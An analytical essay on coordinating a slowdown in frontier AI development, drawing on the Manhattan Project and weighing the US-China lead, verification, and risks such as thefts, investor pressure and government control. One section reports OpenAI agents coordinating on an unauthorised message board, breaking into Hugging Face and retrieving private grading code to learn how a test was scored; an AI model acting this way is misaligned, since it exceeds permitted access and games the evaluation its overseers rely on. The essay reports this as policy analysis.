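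Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that that last phrase gave the general just the wording he needed to withhold engineering knowledge. Groves made full use of it. He kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium, and told the Canadians very little.

Inside the project, though, British and American scientists worked together more closely than they had as separate teams. Britain sent a mission of about 30 scientists to Los Alamos, where the project designed the bombs, and almost a third of the mission's long-term members led research groups. Frisch ran an experiment that helped establish how much uranium the bomb needed. The project's official history called Britain's technical and engineering contribution "practically nil", but Groves thanked the mission for its "great contributions".

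This cooperation absorbed British scientists into a much larger team. The British gave up any hope of building their own bomb during the war, and in exchange their scientists learned how to make one. As the scientists moved closer to the centre of the project, they could tell people outside it less.

Conant had been right to worry about secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, was passing information to the Soviet Union. But Fuchs also did valuable work on the bomb, which the project would have lost if it had excluded the British.

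### How Congress ended the exchange

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill promised to continue their countries' full collaboration after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", according to a note of their conversation, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They rejected a suggestion, which Bohr had been promoting, to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control of it. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

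Brown reports that Roosevelt, who died in April 1945, never told anyone in his government about this promise. Congress also did not know about the Quebec Agreement when it began writing a law on atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon's bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Congress then changed the title of one section of the bill from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August, allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data.

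Historians disagree about how sharp a break the Act was. Lee discusses a recent argument that the United States had wanted a monopoly ever since a bomb began to look feasible, so the Act only confirmed existing policy. Conant's letter supports this view, but the work at Los Alamos shows that American officials would share a great deal when they needed help, which they no longer needed by 1946.

The law preserved the monopoly only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb with help from information Fuchs had given it. Shutting out Britain, a former partner, led it to become another independent nuclear power. Britain secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The United States fully restored cooperation with Britain only in 1958, after Soviet satellites had made Americans feel vulnerable.

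The Quebec partnership depended on two leaders, but one died and the other lost an election. The White House accord on superintelligence similarly depends on a president and six companies, and a later Congress could ignore it or outlaw parts of it.

### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the American project. In the spring of 1940 American officials heard that a large part of a leading research institute in Berlin had been set aside for work on uranium. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and a nuclear programme.

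But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. It expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Some nuclear research continued on a small scale. That same month, Roosevelt approved the plan to put the US Army in charge of the American project. The Manhattan Project was trying to build a bomb before Germany did, but for most of its existence Germany was not making a full-scale attempt.

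The Americans had no reliable way of knowing this at the time, because German secrecy hid the lack of a serious rival, just as American secrecy hid their own progress from Germany. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project did not slow down. Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed using the bomb against Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos that winter because he no longer saw a reason to be there, but nearly everyone else stayed.

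In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been offered terms and refused them. The Nuclear Museum says Groves and the military made every effort to keep the petition from Truman. Dozens of scientists working on the bomb could not be sure that the president would read their petition, although six years earlier a single physicist in Paris had been able to stop a plan for secrecy by refusing to join it.

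A military AGI project might also continue after its leaders learned that their rival had slowed down. By then it would have its own budgets, careers and military plans, and officials could find another reason to keep going. Researchers who would act on the evidence might also never see it. However, the Manhattan Project isn't a clean test of whether a government would keep racing after the only threat had gone, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

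### How far AI resembles the bomb

Gibbons thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons has led policy in the wrong direction. She accepts that the comparison is useful for drawing attention to the danger of giving one person too much responsibility. But a nuclear weapon does damage directly when a leader decides to use it, while much of the harm from AI may come later, when people misuse a model a company has released. She cites two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear field is equivalent to releasing a powerful general-purpose tool to the public.

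Public release of AI models makes some cooperation easier. Anyone who pays for a model can look for flaws in it and warn the developer, whereas British scientists needed Groves's permission to inspect an American plutonium plant. A government could stop this by keeping its best models secret. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had no customers, it would then lose the income from selling them and face objections from businesses that had come to rely on such models.

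In the Financial Times column *AI is not the new "Manhattan Project"*, Tooze (2026) stresses that AI and the bomb differ in who is in charge. The bomb was entirely a state project, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and Wall Street now helps to pay for it. AI's main figures are businesspeople whose large conflicts of interest make people suspicious of their warnings. Szilard faced a little of this suspicion over his patents, but he did not run a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

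Private ownership also makes AI developers harder to absorb into a military project. By November 1941 the US government had approved 16 uranium research contracts, mostly with universities, for a total of about $300,000. The laboratories had no shareholders and little money of their own, so the Army could take over the field by paying for it. AI companies already have money, chips and staff, so a government that wanted to merge them would have to buy them or compel them.

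Szilard's plan failed when one of two leading groups refused, and a slowdown in AI would need at least half a dozen companies in two countries to agree. In 1940, Breit's committee could keep the most important discoveries secret by stopping a handful of papers. That would not work today, because researchers have been publishing the basic methods of modern AI for years and anyone can download capable models. A government could still classify the newest techniques, which companies already try to hide from each other.

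The two cases also differ in the purpose of cooperation. Britain and the United States shared secrets mainly to build a bomb sooner, and Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany. None of them agreed to work more slowly. The history is therefore much better evidence about sharing information than about agreeing to slow down, and it involves allied governments more than competing firms.

The effect of a large lead probably does carry over to AI. The United States cut Britain off when it thought it could finish alone, and let British scientists back in partly because a few of them had skills it wanted. No American AI company is yet as far ahead of its rivals as the United States was of Britain by the end of 1942. A government could give one such a lead by providing it with far more computing power and access to secret data. That company would have Conant's reasons to stop sharing with its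 rivals, except where they knew something it still needed.

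## Whether competition with China leaves room for restraint

The Manhattan Project kept racing after Germany had given up on a full-scale effort, but American AI developers face a rival, China, that is still competing and only months behind. If they slow down alone, they can delay by only about the length of their lead before China catches up. Amodei, the AI Futures Project and Sacks all accept some version of this limit. They disagree about whether it leaves enough time for safety work and whether China would slow down too.

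### How large the lead is

Amodei's estimate, rarely more than 6 to 12 months, is close to the published measurements. Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one capability score. By that score, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The blogger scaling01 explains how the score works in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A statistical method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weaker ones, then finds the capability that best fits each model's results. This lets researchers compare models that took different tests. To measure the lag, they look up when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score.

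This spring, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in fields from mathematics to hacking. Two used questions that the centre or the test's makers had kept private, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers.

In July the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat some recent American models on popular rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American cushion had collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

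How far behind Kimi K3 was depends on the test. scaling01 put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, but more than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among the model's strengths. On Epoch AI's scale, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Kimi K3 did worse in difficult mathematics than a seven-month-old American model.

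Kimi K3 was also well behind the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best American models did about 20 times.

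Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. That figure is little help in judging how far American developers could slow down, because a 3 per cent difference in scores might take one month to close or ten.

All these lags measure how long ago American developers had the capabilities that Chinese developers have now. Anyone planning a slowdown also needs to know how long Chinese developers would take to reach the present American frontier. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, would match Claude Mythos Preview eight to nine months after April, around the end of December. Release dates also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

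The American lead has probably grown since July. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next flagship model, planned for November, may not appear until 2027. One reason is that American companies have become better at stopping rivals from copying their models by distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. If Moonshot loses that access completely, it expects to go a year or more between major releases instead of six months. These details come from unnamed sources. Z.ai has meanwhile released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

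### What a delay costs

By Lifland's estimates, Anthropic lost almost no lead from its six-week training delay, but the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would use up at least half of an average lead and could use up all of a short one.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and agree to give up six months of progress. After four months, they are still four months ahead. The next table shows how two kinds of bad news at that point would change the plan.

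| News after four months | Lead left | Lead if they finish the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2 months |
| A Chinese release shows that the original lead was five months | 1 month | 1 month behind |
| Thieves copy the best American model for a Chinese developer | None | 2 months behind |

Suppose each extra month of safety work cuts the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, and losing the lead to a less careful developer raises it by 10. Another month is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead during it is below 20 per cent. Developers with a four-month lead can be fairly confident that it is, but not once their lead has shrunk to one month, even if their models are just as dangerous as before.

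A theft also makes further delay less useful. American developers can keep improving their own model, but the thief can run the stolen copy without their filters or monitoring. Officials would have a strong case for ending the slowdown, and they would probably make it forcefully. The release of Kimi K3 showed how quickly a surprise can reopen the argument. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the release might lead Washington either to loosen controls on American companies or to take harsher measures against China's AI industry.

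The example is too pessimistic in some ways. A stolen model does not come with the chips to run it at scale or the knowledge of the people who built it. Chinese developers have also advanced partly by learning from American models. They would have less to learn from if American companies released better models less often, so a month of American delay might shorten the American lead by less than a month.

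### Whether safety work fits inside the lead

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His plan relies on export controls to protect the lead while companies slow down. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. On this view, keeping chips away from China stops it from closing the small gap in model intelligence. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot are some evidence that this works.

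Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research. He notes that Amodei says little about international coordination in his second essay and seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Amodei doesn't say so outright, and an agreement with China is still one of his three steps.

Much of their disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take. If it takes 18 months and export controls double a seven-month lead to 14, American developers can do most of it while staying ahead. If it takes five years, the doubled lead covers less than a quarter of the time, and they would need an agreement with China to get the rest. Nobody can reliably estimate how long the work will take. An agreement is therefore worth pursuing even for someone who thinks Amodei is probably right,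 because a domestic slowdown alone fails badly if he is wrong.

Sacks and others who prioritize staying ahead can object to both plans. An estimate of the lead may be wrong by several months, as the arguments over Kimi K3 showed, and a treaty helps only if China complies. But racing ahead has a similar weakness, because it is safe only if developers can control systems they have had little time to study.

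Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that a country trying to slow their developers wants both sides to slow down equally. But the United States could also offer access to chips in return for Chinese restraint. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls out of the talks entirely. That makes sense for the modest exchange of technical advice it proposes, but limiting the speed of AI development would be a much bigger concession, and China would probably want something in return.

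### What China has said and done

Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through industries such as manufacturing and health care. If he is right, China may not be racing to AGI in the way many Americans assume, and its government would give up less by accepting limits on the most advanced models. But Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government, and the government could change its aims once it sees what AGI could do.

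In September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a hotline for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. On 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" at a summit in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

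A hotline would be useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Officials in Washington could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But earlier hotlines between the two countries have often failed. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too long if a swarm of agents is spreading. The governments also have no shared definition of an AI incident.

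*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, argues that such a dialogue can last if officials meet regularly and keep to a narrow subject. Its model is a long-running agreement on military safety at sea. This kind of cooperation, like information-sharing among American companies, requires little of either side and would not slow anyone down.

In November Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay makes it safer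 for Chinese officials and researchers to raise the danger, though it does not commit China to anything. It also weakens the argument that China's leaders would never take a slowdown seriously because they don't believe in the risk.

Other evidence points towards competition. The Associated Press (2026) reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China rejected the accusation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This evidence suggests that China would not simply accept its present place behind the United States,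 but it does not rule out a deal, because a country can want to catch up and still fear losing control of AI.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover restricted models that companies install abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites or apps. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

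Researchers could therefore keep discussing published work across the border, but sharing unpublished work would be riskier. If a Chinese engineer wanted to send a colleague at Anthropic new code that stops agents escaping their test environments, a lawyer would first have to check whether it used a listed technology. Exporters must already register listed technologies in advance while the government prepares the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The exemption also gives researchers a reason to publish safety methods early, though it is less clear how the rules would treat a first publication.

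A Chinese company that wanted to run a restricted model in, say, Malaysia might now need US permission for the chips and Chinese permission for the model. Together, these rules make it slower and legally riskier for researchers in the two countries to work on the same system, even though neither country's rules target safety research.

### What each side could check

An agreement would have to let each government find out whether the other was cheating. How difficult that is depends on what they agree:

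| Agreement | What each side must check | What outsiders can check now |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help with weapons or serious cyberattacks | Whether the other side's models refuse | Models that are open to the public |
| Safety tests before release | Whether developers submit their best models | Very little unless a developer gives access |
| A limit on speed | How much computing power goes into AI research, and whether new models are helping to build the next ones | The approximate size of large data centres, but not what their computers are doing |

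Checks on public models already work reasonably well. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its announcement, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. China would find it harder to check American models. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, but the best American models run only on computers that their developers control, and Anthropic turns away Chinese-controlled firms. Each government would also have to decide who does the checking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in governing frontier AI, none of which is clearly responsible for testing models, and describes a similar problem in China.

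A speed limit is the hardest restraint to verify. Lifland's group would cap the computing power companies use for AI research, whereas Amodei would block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. A cap is probably easier to check between countries, since inspectors can count chips but may never agree on whether a model is safe. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from customer use and find undeclared chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says Chinese developers have tried to make up for their shortage of computing power by smuggling chips and using hardware abroad.

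A country with a lead can accept imperfect inspections. Suppose both sides agree to develop AI at half speed and China secretly continues at full speed, gaining half a month of progress for every month it cheats. If inspectors take six months to notice, China gains three months, and an eight-month American lead shrinks to five. But if American developers had already used four months of the lead on their own slowdown, only one month would remain. China would start from behind, with no such margin, so it might insist on stricter inspections. Lifland hopes an early American pause would persuade China to negotiate, but the longer that pause lasted, the less undetected cheating the United States could tolerate afterwards.

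## Events that could break the coordination in the next two years

A surprise Chinese release or a theft of model weights could end an American slowdown within weeks, but other events are more likely to damage cooperation among developers before the end of 2028. The table lists eight, starting with the most likely. The likelihoods are rough judgements, and only the one for government control is supported by published forecasts.

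| Event | Likelihood | Damage (1 = worst) | What it would mainly end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another serious incident | Almost certain | 8 | Trust between the companies involved |
| Investors push a developer to drop a delay | Likely | 7 | Voluntary delays |
| Safety staff stop talking freely to outsiders | Likely | 4 | Early warnings and outside testing |
| A developer relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weaker | About even | 6 | Public safety commitments |
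| One developer secretly pulls far ahead | One in three | 3 | Hopes of a joint slowdown, then most sharing |
| China takes the lead, or a theft of top American weights becomes known | One in four | 5 | Hopes of a joint slowdown |
| The US government takes control of a developer | One in five | 1 | Everything, if it merges the developers |
| War or a blockade over Taiwan | Under one in ten | 2 | All contact with China, and any slowdown |

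The two worst events come last because a government would have to take a drastic step to cause them. Incidents and impatient shareholders are much more common, but they would usually leave most cooperation in place.

### Another incident like the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. An OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) says that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved its private grading code.

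So far the break-in has united developers more than it has divided them. It was one of Amodei's two reasons for proposing a slowdown, and three rival leaders agreed with him within a day. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by 5 August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. The companies had mixed motives, since they were also pitching ideas that would help them keep getting federal contracts.

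OpenAI also responded on its own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August, describes tighter security for its research systems and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. The monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If each job needs a fifth more computing power, OpenAI can do about 83 jobs with the computing power that a rival without monitoring would use for 100. OpenAI will find that hard to sustain for years unless its rivals take on a similar overhead.

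California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The lawsuit gives other companies a reason to admit less about their own accidents.

The next incident could be much more divisive if the victim is a competitor. Suppose OpenAI's agents got into the computers where Google DeepMind trains its models. DeepMind could not immediately tell whether the agents had copied its research or whether anyone had ordered the attack. Its engineers would need OpenAI's logs to stop the agents, but OpenAI's lawyers might not want to release them because they would also be evidence in a lawsuit.

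The first sign of trouble would be the responsible company taking several days to share its logs. Developers could prepare by agreeing now on a deadline for sharing logs and on an outside investigator, and by asking Congress to bar courts from treating shared logs as an admission of fault.

### Investors and stock listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Basu reports that the company's prospectus, which leaked in September, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI has put off its own listing until it can "make confident safety decisions", but the private funding it was seeking would value it at about $1.4 trillion.

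Valuations this high depend on profits that are years away, so even a short delay looks expensive. Suppose investors value a company at $2 trillion and discount future profits by 10 per cent a year. Delaying all those profits by six weeks would reduce the company's value by about $22 billion, and a six-month delay would reduce it by about $93 billion.

The loss could be much larger if customers left during the delay and never came back, which is more likely if rivals don't wait. Shareholders therefore have a stronger reason to oppose a delay by one company than a rule that applies to every company. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay, but it had been public for less than two weeks and had not yet missed a sales forecast because of safety work.

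An early warning would be a change in how executives talk to investors, such as starting to promise release dates. Tying bonuses to those dates would be another, as would OpenAI setting a date for its stock market listing without explaining what had made it more confident about safety.

Anthropic's prospectus discloses existential risks, which may help the company resist shareholder pressure against safety delays. Shareholders who bought after reading about those risks will find it harder to claim they were misled. Routine waiting periods, such as the 14 days Anthropic waits before using new models for research, also help because investors can plan for them.

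### Safety staff who stop talking

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, though talking to METR was part of the job.

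Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed. OpenAI has secrets it needs to protect, but the case could discourage useful conversations even if the company applied its rules fairly. When a researcher warns an outside tester about a dangerous model, other people get most of the benefit, while the researcher risks being fired. Staff who don't know exactly what the rules allow will probably say less. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

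The timing was awkward because Altman had promised less than a month earlier to let outside testers work inside OpenAI. Such testers depend on staff to tell them where to look, and without candid colleagues they could miss a problem that everyone on a team knows about.

Reorganisations can also break contacts between companies. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, safety staff at other companies may no longer know whom to contact at OpenAI.

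Better security could also weaken coordination between developers. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of concerning behaviour by insiders. This is a sensible way to catch a spy, but it might also make honest employees nervous about discussing their work with people outside the company.

Closed channels rank fairly high for damage because they would weaken the sharing and testing that developers already do, whereas a joint slowdown is still only a hope. The first public signs would probably be later or less detailed reports from evaluators and fewer papers co-written by researchers at rival companies. Each developer could reduce the risk by listing in writing what staff may tell evaluators without permission and promising not to punish anyone who follows the list.

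### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some safety policies let a developer do less if its competitors are less careful. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
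- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Google DeepMind included a looser version in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, coincidentally the day Hegseth threatened the company over military use of Claude. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

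Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI's last condition would let it lower its safeguards to just above 3. They should fall no further unless the competitor's score drops, so the least careful developer sets the minimum for everyone who uses such a clause.

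OpenAI's condition about overall risk could become easier to meet as the competitor's model becomes more dangerous, even though it looks like the strongest protection. If anyone can already download a model that hacks power stations, OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards adds little risk. That may be true when the first company makes this argument, but much less so after three have.

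Cooperation among AI developers could be tested soon. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Chinese developers may match Claude Mythos Preview, another strong hacking model, within weeks. If they let people download such a model, users could remove its safeguards.

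OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, but companies may change the wording of their policies first. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and could tighten or loosen the clause. A law that set minimum safeguards would limit how far any company could relax its own.

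Conditional promises can also encourage caution. Anthropic has made some commitments that take effect when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations. If OpenAI made the same kind of promise, each company might wait for the other to go first. Evaluators inside both companies could resolve this by confirming that both were ready.

### One developer far ahead in secret

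Recursive self-improvement could give one company a large lead before anyone outside noticed. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this, which the company would consider crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what they cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if the rate of AI progress doubled, automated research was a plausible cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

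Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power each year and triples what its methods achieve with a given amount of computing power, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, it would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

A small lead can grow quickly. If a developer is two months ahead and starts moving at twice its rivals' speed, it makes 12 months of progress in the next six months while they make six. Its lead is then eight months, about what American models have typically had over Chinese ones. The developer could hide most of this lead by selling an older model and using its best one only for research.

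METR estimated in November that Anthropic's speed had doubled, which is close to the threshold, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's test compares progress in overall capability with the fastest progress it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The finding makes it quite plausible that Anthropic will cross the threshold by the end of 2028, though it does not prove that it already has.

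A developer eight months ahead of its rivals would learn little from them and could lose a lot by letting them test its best model. The rivals might also abandon their own delays to catch up. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with the leader and assist it in roughly this situation, but the leader would have to reveal its progress before anyone could help.

A developer's use of computing power may give the earliest clue that it has pulled ahead. If it has found a much better use for its chips, it might limit customers' usage or raise prices while building data centres faster than its sales justify. Evaluators would know sooner if they could see its internal models, and a 60-to-90-day wait before using new models for research would slow the growth of its lead. Researchers who change jobs would also spread some of its methods, unless the company stopped them.

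### A Chinese lead or a known theft

Chinese developers are still months behind, so they are unlikely to take a clear lead soon. Theft is a more serious possibility. Spies may already have copied an important model without anyone knowing, but a theft could frighten American developers into abandoning a delay only once it became public.

AI companies' defences do not yet match the threat. Anthropic recommends that all developers close to automating their research have roughly level-four security on RAND's five-level scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought AI companies were at least a level below that in 2025. The recommendation does not commit Anthropic to reaching level four itself, but the company has committed to "moonshot" research on unusually strong security.

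*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Government help would make a theft less likely, but too much of it could shut out embedded evaluators and foreign researchers, as a secret national project would.

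A theft would probably strengthen cooperation on security. American companies already share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, and a theft would give them more reason to warn each other about hackers, but it would also weaken their reasons to slow down. A Chinese lead ranks fifth for damage because of this mixed effect, even though it would be a huge political shock.

If a new Chinese model made the same unusual errors as an unreleased American one, researchers would suspect theft before any official confirmed it. Developers planning a slowdown could agree in advance on how much to shorten it after a theft, so they would not have to choose between ignoring the theft and racing at full speed.

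### Emergency powers and a national project

The president could direct an AI company without buying it. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets him make companies put government orders ahead of those from other customers. It also lets him require companies to accept contracts and control how they distribute goods and services. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that governments regularly use the power to prioritize their orders, but have barely used the power to allocate goods since the Korean War, when they rationed metals such as copper and aluminium.

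Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's reach depends on what the government demands. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its product. Neither argument is certain to win, though the Act's broad wording may favour the government.

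Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Companies may reject orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. An order might also violate free speech if courts treat training decisions as expression. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth threatened to make the company tailor its model to the military's needs, which sounds closer to retraining.

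The same distinction would matter in a slowdown. If a developer had finished a model but was holding it back, the government could order a copy, and the developer could object that it did not yet supply that model to anyone. An order to restart a postponed training run would be harder to justify, because the product would not exist.

An order that reassigned computing power might do more damage than either. The president can restrict civilian supply of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that case is easier to make for chips than for software that anyone with the weights can copy. If he moved chips from three developers to a fourth, he would begin a national project without merging any companies. The favoured developer would soon have a lead, and the others would have little reason to keep cooperating with it.

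The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Act against Anthropic, but a weaker company might have given in, since ignoring an order under the Act is a crime. Political opposition is another obstacle to using the Act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

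Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The administration was still invoking the Act in October to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, which suggests Congress had renewed it. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and allow priority orders only in declared emergencies or disasters. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says this restriction could narrow the president's power, but he could still declare the emergency himself.

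The Act could also protect cooperation. It lets the government set up voluntary agreements between companies that might otherwise violate competition law, as The Conference Board explains. The section on those agreements is among the few that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A president who wanted developers to slow down together might therefore be able to shield them from cases like the subscribers' lawsuit without waiting for Congress. Trump has rejected a slowdown, so this is unlikely to happen before January 2029 unless he changes his mind.

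The government is already gaining influence in less dramatic ways:

- The administration has an unpublished framework that amounts to a licensing system for AI models, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October. It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it did, it could end testing by Britain's AI institute.
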